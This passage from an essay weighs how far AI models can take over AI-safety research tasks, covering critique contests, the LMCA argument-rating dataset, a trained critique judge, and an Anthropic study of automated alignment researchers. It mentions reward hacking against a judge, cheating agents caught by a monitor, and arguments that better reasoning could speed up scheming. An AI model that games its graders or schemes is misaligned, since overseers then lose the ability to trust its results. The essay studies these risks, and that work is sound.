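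One entry examined a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, training a strong model on answers from a weaker one. Three judges gave the critique 9, 7 and 4 out of 10 for accuracy. The researcher Nate Soares gave it an overall rating of 2 because he thought it was superficial and ignored whether the idea would help with the dangers of much more capable AI. Another judge thought the critics were far too pessimistic because they overlooked the paper's finding that the strong model doesn't simply copy the weak one's mistakes.

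The contestants worked mostly from the papers, although one pair also cited their own experiments to question a result. A current model can read the same papers, and a good one could plausibly write better critiques than many of these entries. The contest can't confirm this because its results only compare the contestants with each other. It does show that human critiques aren't always good, and that experts may disagree about which ones are.

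The critiques that are hardest to replace come from people who have run the experiment themselves, worked at the organisation or know someone who has. But these people often have reasons to keep quiet.

### Who can criticise freely

AI safety is a small field, and a researcher who criticises a lab may later need a job, a grant or a favour from someone who works there. Omega said that signing its writers' names would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume that the writers were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

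*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, argued that anonymous criticism is easy to abuse. It invoked the right to face one's accuser and asked the critics to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The request is reasonable because readers can't tell whether an anonymous critic works for a rival. In a field this small, though, a full list of affiliations might identify the critics as surely as their names. A commenter on *Omega's Shortform* strongly disagreed with both critiques but still offered to help with future ones, because they wanted more people to examine organisations in the field.

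A model has no career to protect, and anybody can ask it to criticise a famous lab without the lab finding out who asked. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI built most of the models that reviewed best in these tests, and all three publish AI safety research. The companies also have ties to some of the tests. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's reviews. Two of the four people behind *Tampered ML* work at Anthropic and another was in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic's models came top in that test. This isn't evidence of bias, but an independent team should repeat the result.

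None of these tests measures whether a model is less critical of its maker's research. A simple way to test this would be to plant the same errors in copies of a paper that differ only in the company named as the author, then see whether Claude finds fewer errors when that company is Anthropic. It might even find more, if its training has made it overcorrect to avoid seeming biased.

Until somebody runs that experiment, a critic can use models from several companies, as Skepthical does. This protects somewhat against bias towards one company, but less against blind spots the models share. Models tended to sort papers alike in TaxoBench, so agreement between three models may be weaker evidence than agreement between three people.

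Authors can use the same tools before they publish. If they honestly fix the errors that the model finds, readers who later run the same check will learn little from it. A dishonest author could also keep rewording a weak paper until the model finds no more problems. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* warns that people can game AI reviewers, and authors can practice on a free or cheap one as often as they like. It is much harder for them to prepare for a critique from a former colleague who remembers which experiments were left out of the paper.

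## How well models tell good critiques from bad ones

GiveWell's staff had to spend time sorting AI critiques because most were useless and the models couldn't pick out the best. Better writing alone wouldn't remove the need for sorting. Someone who generates a hundred objections to a paper still has to work out which two are right. If that takes an expert all afternoon, it hardly matters that the objections were quick to generate. A model that ranked them reliably would do most of the sorting. It would also compete directly with human critics, because readers often know several problems with a paper already and want to know which is serious.

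It is easy to test a judge on planted errors because the tester knows the answer, but many disputes in AI safety have no answer key. If a critic claims that a training method will stop working on AIs far more capable than people, nobody can yet build such an AI to check. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions conceptual in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, meaning that they have no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling them, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether utilitarianism is correct is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, mathematicians can prove that a set of requirements for a voting system is contradictory, but they can't prove which requirements a good system should meet.

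Much of AI safety falls into this category. Cooper points out that it involves reasoning about AIs more capable than any human, which has no obvious precedent, and that people may have to get some decisions right the first time.

### Rating the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and Oesterheld's team built a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) to test how well models judge conceptual arguments. It relies on the idea that people can often agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that it gives counterintuitive answers in some well-known moral dilemmas, or that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that the first objection threatens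 something central to the view but relies on intuition. They can also agree that the second is hard to answer but irrelevant if Alice's claim was only about finite cases.

Each item in LMCA consists of a position text, a critique of it and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The positions come mostly from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and cover subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. People wrote about half the critiques in the 2025 edition and language models wrote the rest. The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

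| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | What share of the critique adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one problem |
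| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who had fully believed the position should now be about 75% confident in it. Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they score models, because raters often can't agree on how to divide it between centrality and strength. Suppose a critic complains that a voting system fails some requirement, but the requirement is unimportant. One rater may call this a weak attack on a central claim and another a strong attack on a minor one, but both will give it a low product.

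The overall rating starts from this product, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, errors and writing. Under the rubric, a perfect refutation in a rambling critique full of mistakes might get only 0.5. Appeals to authority earn no strength, so "most philosophers reject this" counts for nothing without a reason. A critic who finds a loophole in a proposed alignment technique gets a high score even if the loophole would be easy to fix. These rules are sensible for a research critique, since whoever proposed the technique would want to know about the loophole.

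### The people behind the ratings

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 edition. Five other people rated between 25 and 211 each, mainly to check her ratings. Rating a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, and some longer ones took over half an hour, according to the announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*. Except in some early ratings, the raters couldn't see who or what had written a critique, although they could often guess when it was a language model.

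When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed why. An expert who had missed something the other noticed, such as another way to read the position, could then add a new rating, and the original stayed in the dataset. Cooper also reviewed the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest language models.

Four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques to measure how much they agreed, and two more experts rated some of the critiques. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the results, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Most large differences shrank to 0.3 or less. These differences came largely from different readings of the text, or from different views on how much detail a critic must supply to refute a position. Three large disagreements remained, one of them because raters found different things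 intuitive.

The August 2026 edition of the dataset contains 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts, with 2,140 ratings, up from 951 critiques, 442 position texts and 1,458 ratings in the 2025 paper. Results from the two editions are not directly comparable, partly because the team also changed the main score.

### One good critique and one poor one

One position text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain descriptions, the first of what Dahlia believes and the second of how reliable she is.

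One poor critique in the dataset is that the premise about Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise does contain the word, but only to describe what Dahlia believes, which doesn't imply that her belief is true.

A good critique of the same text attacks the other premise. For the argument to work, "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" has to mean, among other things, that whenever she believes somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument already had a moral premise. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

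Claude Opus 4 gave the poor critique 0.9. It wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues call this one of the model's largest mistakes, and typical of models that reach a wrong conclusion without thinking much. They found that showing models a few examples first could make them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

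The critiques are easy to confuse because both grant that the argument is valid and claim to find a hidden "ought" in a premise. A judge has to work out what each premise commits the speaker to, since an objection can sound like a respectable philosophical move and still be wrong.

### Scoring the mistake

The main score in the 2025 paper, the weighted pairwise ranking error, measures how often a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, and gives more weight to pairs that the expert rated far apart. Let *r*₁ be the expert's overall rating of the better critique and *r*₂ the rating of the worse one. The loss for the pair is

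- 0 if the model also rates the better critique higher;
- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if the model rates the worse critique higher;
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ 2 if the model rates them equally.

The losses are then averaged, first over all the pairs for each position and then over positions. If the expert's ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, putting the pair in the wrong order gives a loss of only 0.02, which makes sense because the expert might have reversed such a narrow preference on another day.

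Cooper rated the good critique of the Dahlia argument 1 and the poor one 0, so ranking them in the wrong order gives a loss of 1, the largest possible. The paper reports that Opus 4 rated the poor critique 0.9, but doesn't report its rating of the good one. If Opus 4 rated the good critique below 0.9, its loss was 1. If it rated both 0.9, its loss was 0.5. If it rated the good critique 0.95, its loss was 0, even though it had rated a worthless critique as excellent.

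For someone choosing between these two critiques, that zero would be fair, since the model would have pointed them to the right one. It would be misleading for someone with only the poor critique to look at. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a second score that compares the ratings themselves. Half of it is the difference in the overall rating. The other half is a weighted mix of the differences in the remaining ratings, with the most weight on centrality times strength. For the poor critique, Opus 4 matched Cooper on everything except strength (0.9 against 0), correctness (1 against 0) and overall (0.9 against 0), so its loss was

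0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

Its average over the dataset was 0.24, so this was a bad miss even by its own standards.

### How close the models have come to the experts

The table shows the ranking error of some of the models in the 2025 paper. Random ratings lose half the available points on average, so their error of 0.173 implies a maximum error of about 0.346. The last column shows each error as a fraction of that maximum.

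| Model | Ranking error | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 43% |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 50% |

The reader in the earlier example has a hundred critiques, two of them right. If a model wrongly ordered 23% of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong critique, each right critique would have about 23 of the 98 wrong ones above it on average, compared with 49 in random order. GPT-5 would therefore have saved this reader about half the work, which is useful but far from putting the two right critiques first. An ordinary batch might be easier to sort, because LMCA includes critiques that the team picked for being hard for the best models.

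Newer and larger models from each company generally judged critiques better than older and smaller ones. Extra "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before answering, made little difference. It made Claude Opus 4.1 slightly better and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. The team guesses that companies train models to think this way mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to judging critiques.

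In September 2025, the experts' ratings were still closer to one another than to those of GPT-5, the best model, though not by a huge margin. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 on the second score, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. The gaps were similar for two other raters.

In August 2026, the team, by then at Redwood Research, launched a broader measure with Anthropic. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 that combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD makes up 20% and checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give two events a higher chance of both happening than it gives to either one. The last 20% comes from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice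 questions about decisions in which someone can predict what the model will do or the model has to deal with copies of itself.

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Companies have released more models since then, so the best score is probably higher now. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. The team keeps a public leaderboard.

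Even a perfect judge wouldn't be expected to score 100, because the human ratings are noisy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score in the index is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. From the experts' agreement with one another, the team estimates that the best possible judge would reach about 85. With full marks on the other two tests, the ceiling for the whole index is

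0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Forty percent of the index measures skills other than judging critiques. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so further gains in the index have to come from LMCA and ACCoRD. Even with full marks on DTBench and ACCoRD, Opus 5 would need at least 56 on LMCA to reach its index score of 73.6, so its judgments correlate with the experts' at 0.56 or more. The estimated best is 0.85.

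Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, about a year after the launch, when it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another or from an expert. They extrapolate from less than two years of scores, and two of the people behind the index work at Anthropic, whose model leads it. But there is little doubt that models are improving, because the 2025 paper found the same steady improvement across models from several companies.

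### Training a judge on a few hundred ratings

Researchers can also use expert ratings to train a model to judge critiques better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model small enough for researchers to retrain themselves. The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9 for each critique. The researchers calculate its rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. They train the model so that these probabilities form a bell curve around the expert's rating. This training penalizes answers close to the expert's only slightly, which is reasonable when the expert isn't certain either.

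With this method, the expert only has to give each critique a number. Training the model on written reasoning instead would require someone to write an example explanation for every critique, which takes far more work than rating it.

The researchers trained the model on 343 critiques and tested it on others. They repeated this with five different splits of the data, and the trained model beat the original every time. On average, it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that hadn't had this training.

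Most of the improvement was on worthless critiques. In one of the five tests, 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less, 58 written by language models and 42 by people. The original model rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or more. The trained model rated none of the 100 that high.

The gap between 29% and 10% may have arisen because the original model confused fluent, confident prose with good argument. If so, that is a problem for anyone who uses one model to grade another's critiques. But the dataset may exaggerate the problem, because the LMCA team used model judges to choose which model-written critiques to include and deliberately kept some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. The numbers are also small, since 29% is about 17 of 58 critiques and 10% is about four of 42.

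The improvement remained when the researchers tested the trained model on reworded versions of the critiques, which suggests that training didn't simply teach it to rate chatbot-sounding prose lower. A uniform drop in ratings couldn't explain the improvement either, because it wouldn't change the order of any pair. The results were less clear for Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the original model in two of the five tests.

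The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained longer in one of the five tests. The ranking error on English critiques fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after the usual amount and 0.053 after four times as much. The Mandarin error fell from 0.098 to 0.055. The longer run used only 262 critiques because the researchers set some aside to monitor progress. The result comes from one split of the data, but it suggests that even the 50% figure understates how much a few hundred ratings can help.

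### What an expert's ratings are worth

At five to 15 minutes each, 343 ratings would take an expert between 29 and 86 hours, plus time to write or find the critiques and settle disagreements. The rating alone is roughly one or two weeks of work, and it produced a judge that can rate any number of further critiques at almost no cost. A rating tells readers how seriously to take a critique, and it can also improve a model's judgment of critiques that nobody has written yet.

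Other teams can also reuse ratings for purposes the raters never considered. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version of LMCA with 763 human-written critiques to test a model before and after training meant to change its character. This required no more work from the raters, whereas a written review usually has to be updated before it is useful again.

Models learn little from ratings of critiques they all judge correctly already, and may learn much more from ratings of critiques on which good models disagree. To find such disagreements, the LMCA team generated many critiques, had its best model judges rate them, and added to the dataset the ones the judges disagreed on. When the team announced the dataset, only a small minority of the items were about AI safety or decision theory, so an AI safety researcher could add more by rating critiques from their own area than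 by rating more critiques in general philosophy.

More ratings won't necessarily add more value. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* doesn't report how the error changes as ratings are added, and its best result came from longer training on fewer ratings. Researchers therefore can't tell from the study whether the next 300 ratings would be as useful as the first 300. If models do reach the experts' level on LMCA in 2027, more ratings of the same difficulty will add little, and researchers will need arguments that are hard even for the experts.

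LMCA is also available only on request, and at first the team usually considered requests only from people or organisations it knew or could easily assess. This limits how useful each rating is, but publishing all of it would let companies train their models on it, and a high score would then mean less.

The next step would be to use a trained judge's scores as a reward for training a model to produce better arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* warns that the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead. If the judge overrates a certain kind of objection, the model could learn to raise it everywhere, and its scores would rise while its critiques got worse. Experts would then have to keep rating new critiques to check whether the judge's scores were still accurate, so even a very good judge wouldn't remove the need for human ratings.

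Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen argued on Redwood Research's blog in October 2026 for making models better at conceptual reasoning. Some people think this would make AI more dangerous. In a reply, *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops this from turning into scheming. Models that reason better about conceptual questions might form consistent goals of their own sooner, before people have got as much help from them as they could on narrower tasks.

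Cooper and her co-authors concede that faster scheming would be a serious harm, but they expect the benefit to safety research to be larger. The disagreement is itself conceptual, and no benchmark will settle it soon. It matters most for ratings that companies use as training data for general models. A judge that outputs only a number seems much less worrying, but its makers hope to use judges like it to train general models. Anyone who rates critiques to help safety should therefore care who gets the ratings and how they use them.

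### From short texts to research papers

The quality of an LMCA critique usually depends on its reasoning, which a rater can assess by reading the critique alongside the position text. The positions range from a single line to essays of many pages, though the examples in the paper are no longer than a paragraph. A critique of an alignment experiment might depend on a setting in the code, a result in an appendix or an uncited paper. A judge that can spot the flaw in the Dahlia argument might still miss all of these.

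The rubric is also more lenient about facts than a careful reader of research would be. Under it, raters should check empirical claims that are easy to check, but may otherwise go by how plausible the claims sound. That is sensible for philosophy, where little depends on such claims. A critique of an experiment, however, could depend entirely on a plausible but false claim about what an earlier study found.

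Raters also have to ignore whether they already knew an objection, so one that appears in every textbook scores as well as a new one. This makes ratings fairer, because they don't depend on what each rater has read. But researchers mostly want to hear about problems they don't know, and LMCA can't show whether a model would recognise them.

Another problem is that the ratings depend heavily on one person. Of the 1,461 critiques in the current edition, at least 782 have only one rating, and nearly all of those ratings are Cooper's. The other experts' ratings are usually close to hers, but not always. One position text claims that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. A critic replies that someone born without legs is no freer to walk than someone whose legs were removed by their government. Cooper gave this critique 0.35, while three colleagues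 gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A model trained to match her ratings would learn to rate such arguments lower than most of the team does.

Cooper's ratings also became more reliable when she double-checked them. In the group of 52 critiques, her first ratings differed from the experts' final average by 0.123 on the second score, and her double-checked ratings by 0.077. Most people who ask for an opinion on a critique get a quick first opinion. Even the first ratings were closer to the final average than those of GPT-5, the best model of 2025. The experts' first ratings differed from that average by between 0.081 and 0.127, and GPT-5's by 0.169.

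The four people who gave most of the ratings in 2025 also worked on the project together, and they may share views that other philosophers would dispute. Cooper and her colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. They found that differences in interpretation caused far more trouble than differences in philosophical outlook. That is reassuring, but using raters who already disagreed about philosophy would be a stronger test.

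Experts agree much less in some other cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests Gemma-4 31B on a different set of arguments, which three experts had rated for quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement on how the arguments rank and 0 is none, pairs of experts agreed at between 0.43 and 0.55, and the model's ratings agreed with each expert's at 0.45 to 0.47. By that measure the model is as good as another expert, but that is a modest achievement when the experts agree so little.

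In the same work, a smaller version of Gemma was asked to choose the better of two arguments. In about a third of cases it gave no consistent preference, because it either called a tie or changed its answer when the order of the arguments was reversed. The larger version did this in 11% of cases. A researcher who uses a model to compare critiques can run each comparison in both orders and ignore any preference that changes with the order.

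Style cues may mislead judges more as models improve. In the 2025 edition of LMCA, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones the team wrote were almost always strong. A judge could therefore do fairly well just by guessing who wrote each critique, as Cooper and her colleagues warn. The test with reworded critiques makes it less likely that the trained Qwen model relied on wording alone, but the model could still have used features that survive rewording, such as a critique's organisation or number of points. A judge that relies on such features would become less accurate once models start to write good critiques, and would underrate the best ones most.

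The hardest problem is that the experts may be wrong. If Cooper and her colleagues all missed a flaw in a critique and a model noticed it, the model's score would go down. Cooper reviews her biggest disagreements with the strongest models, which gives them some chance to correct her, but she still decides who is right. A high score on LMCA is therefore evidence that a model judges like these experts, and it is evidence of good judgment only to the extent that the experts judge well.

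Tests with a known answer avoid this problem. Claude Opus 5 was among the strongest models at telling sound experimental designs from deliberately weakened ones. It also leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which suggests that the index measures more than how well a model imitates Cooper. For a closer check, researchers could collect critiques that predicted an experiment's outcome before anyone ran it, and have experts and models rate them without knowing the result. If the critiques the models rated highest were right as often as those the experts rated highest, researchers could trust a model to sort critiques even where its ratings differ from an expert's.

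## Whether experimental work keeps its value for human researchers

Someone will still have to run experiments if models can write surveys and judge critiques, because experiments produce facts that no search tool could have found. But an agent that can write code and rent computing power can run them too, so human researchers who turn to experiments may not be needed there either.

### Why experiments may be easier to automate than arguments

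The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. What he calls "number go up" work has a single number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. What he calls normal science, which includes most of biology and physics, has no such number. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can settle many disagreements by running another experiment or checking the mathematics. People have to judge the third kind, conceptual research, mainly by argument.

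Alignment research includes all of these. Making a model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users at the expense of the truth) is "number go up" work if a good test of sycophancy exists. Much of interpretability is closer to normal science. The first proposals for supervising AIs more capable than people were conceptual research when they appeared in 2018, because nobody could test them yet.

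Carlsmith expects work that people can check by experiment to be easier to automate than conceptual research. If developers can tell when an AI has done a job well, they can train it on that judgment or keep adjusting it until its work improves. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it. People's record of evaluating conceptual research is much weaker, since disagreements in philosophy can last for centuries.

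Carlsmith was asking how to make advanced AI safe in time, not giving career advice. But if he is right, the usual case for moving into experimental work has a problem, because the clear measurements and repeatable results that make an experiment convincing also make it easier to automate.

He accepts that the opposite could happen. In 2025 he already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and models can learn to argue without laboratory experiments. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have kept rising, so conceptual work isn't clearly safe from automation either.

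### The assumptions inside an experiment

A commenter on the essay replied that ordinary experiments depend on conceptual thinking far more than Carlsmith's categories suggest. The commenter wanted to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release to signal to one another. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. The lower figure seemed to come from measuring how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells, on the assumption that reabsorption removes it. The commenter believed the chemical mostly drifts out of the gap, in which case the experimenters had measured the wrong thing.

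Repeating both experiments wouldn't expose the mistake, because each would give the same result again. Someone who trusted only measurements might conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. Finding the error requires asking whether the first experiment measured reabsorption at all. The original paper may not hint at the problem, since its authors may not have noticed they were assuming anything. The commenter expected the same flaw in some of the alignment experiments Carlsmith had in mind.

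Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such thoughts, but said his categories depend on how people check a piece of work, not on the skills needed to produce it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but people could test its predictions, so he doesn't count it as conceptual research. If an AI suggested that the one-millisecond figure measured drift, biologists could test that too.

The commenter answered that this works only for the mistakes an AI points out. A reader can usually check a model's claim that a paper has overlooked an important idea, but can't confirm a claim that nothing is missing without searching for the gap themselves. Carlsmith replied that every science faces this difficulty, so it gives no special reason to expect alignment to lag behind. That may be right, but a researcher who notices what a measurement leaves out is still doing something that developers will find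 hard to train AI to do, in any science.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many tasks that are hard to supervise, so even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a system is safe.

### How an automated alignment researcher works

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tests agents on alignment work that is unusually easy to check. The researchers did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, using Anthropic's models. Each agent, which they call an automated alignment researcher (AAR), has to find a way of training a small language model that reduces one alignment failure without making the model much worse at other things.

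They chose ten failures that researchers have already studied widely. Besides sycophancy, these include stating things the model knows to be false, making claims that a source doesn't support, revealing private information, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

A run starts with four agents searching the web, reading papers and writing a shared survey of existing methods. Five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel. Each AAR reads the survey and the scores so far, searches the web again, ranks a few ideas and writes up the top one as a short paper without results. Other models check that the code matches the paper and obeys the rules, which forbid using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The AAR then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program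 scores it, and the result goes on a leaderboard and a forum that all five AARs can read. The AARs repeat this until the scores stop improving or 48 hours have passed.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model that gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure is measured on three to five benchmarks or benchmark subsets, and the AARs try to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 50%, 40% and 10% of the three gaps, its overall score is 27%, compared with an ordinary average of 33%. If any one benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero, so an AAR can't score well by doing extremely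 well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

The AARs made progress on all ten failures. In each case, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AARs never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and in nearly all cases improved behaviour in automated conversations designed to provoke the failure. The team's monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which they reported as a winner.

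In a test closer to what an AI company would need, they also had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on the automated conversations, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This comparison probably makes the AAR look better than it is, because it was working directly to raise that score.

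### The agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods under the same rules. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the team implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

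The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, the agents had little to beat because no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average, so the overall average slightly overstates their speed.

An AAR costs about $4 an hour in fees for using the model, and the researchers cost $150 an hour. With five AARs running at once, 6.4 hours comes to

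5 × 6.4 × $4 = $128,

compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. Even a full 48-hour run would cost $960 in fees. The $4 doesn't include processors, or the time of the people who designed the system and chose the benchmarks.

The contest was unfair to the humans in two ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge both. The researchers wrote a proposal and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each one. Few researchers would expect their first idea to work unchanged. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their measured scores a standard deviation of two percentage points, the top method would look about five points better than it was. Luck is unlikely to explain the gains on benchmarks the agents never saw, so the methods seem to work. But we don't know how well a researcher would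 have done with 150 tries, or someone from a leading lab with more time.

For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. For someone deciding what to work on, though, the agents' extra attempts are a real advantage, since few people could make 150 by hand.

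Giving the AARs human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the AARs chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, five AARs each started from a different human idea. Their search was broader at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods and the final result was no better.

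The ideas may have been too similar. On deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. People who have read the literature on a well-studied problem tend to think of what it suggests, and the agents have read the same literature.

Among experimental tasks, human work has therefore lost the most value in improving training methods against established benchmarks, at least when each experiment is short. If each experiment takes 30 minutes of training, five agents can run 150 of them in about 15 hours. If each took a week, the same search would take 30 weeks, and the choice of which experiment to run first would matter far more. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will need such long experiments, but their results give no reason to assume that people would choose the first experiment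 better than an agent would.

### What a survey did for the agents

The AAR study is also a rare test of whether a literature review improves the research that follows it. Chen and colleagues removed different parts of the system and reran the search for ways to reduce sycophancy. The table gives the share of the gap that the best method closed.

| What the AARs could use | Share closed |
|---|---|
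| Web, literature review and shared forum | 23.3% |
| Web and literature review | 17.1% |
| Literature review and shared forum | 29.4% |
| Shared forum only | 20.7% |

The experiment is only weak evidence that the machine-written literature review helped. Without web access, removing the review cut the result from 29.4% to 20.7%, a drop of nearly a third. But the full system, which had both the review and the web, scored only 23.3%. It is hard to see why web access would make the agents so much worse, so chance is the more likely explanation. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps.

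Even if later runs confirm the effect, that wouldn't mean people should write more surveys. The AARs' survey is more like a recipe book than a review article. Each entry explains one method's main idea, when it should work, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it. Agents wrote it for other agents, and nobody compared it with a human-written survey or an expert-corrected version. A survey author could learn a lot from that comparison, as long as each version got enough runs to tell a real difference from noise.

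The agents' methods also followed the literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that goes back to a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. Agents that rely on a survey may never try a promising line of work that the survey leaves out, and their own searches may well turn up the same popular papers.

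Favoring popular methods didn't obviously hurt the scores, which kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly. But rising scores don't show how well a neglected approach would have done. The team tested this on two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, by accepting only methods that another model rated as surprising. On power seeking, the resulting method did far better than the ordinary winner in the automated conversations. On sycophancy, it did worse than the ordinary winner and barely better than no training.

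An expert who knows about a neglected method might therefore help the agents by adding it to their survey. The human ideas in this study weren't especially unusual, though. On the same 1-to-100 novelty scale, models rated the human ideas 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the ordinary AAR winners. Models may be poor judges of novelty, but these ratings give no reason to expect people to add variety unless they know something that the standard papers leave out.

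### Questions without a score

METR, which tests AI agents, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that when progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they do much worse when the work requires strategic judgment.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that is much harder to check. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differs from what it was built to handle. Neither paper was public, so an agent couldn't look up the answer. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, separate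 computing credits for experiments, and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

They gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that performed so well as an AAR.

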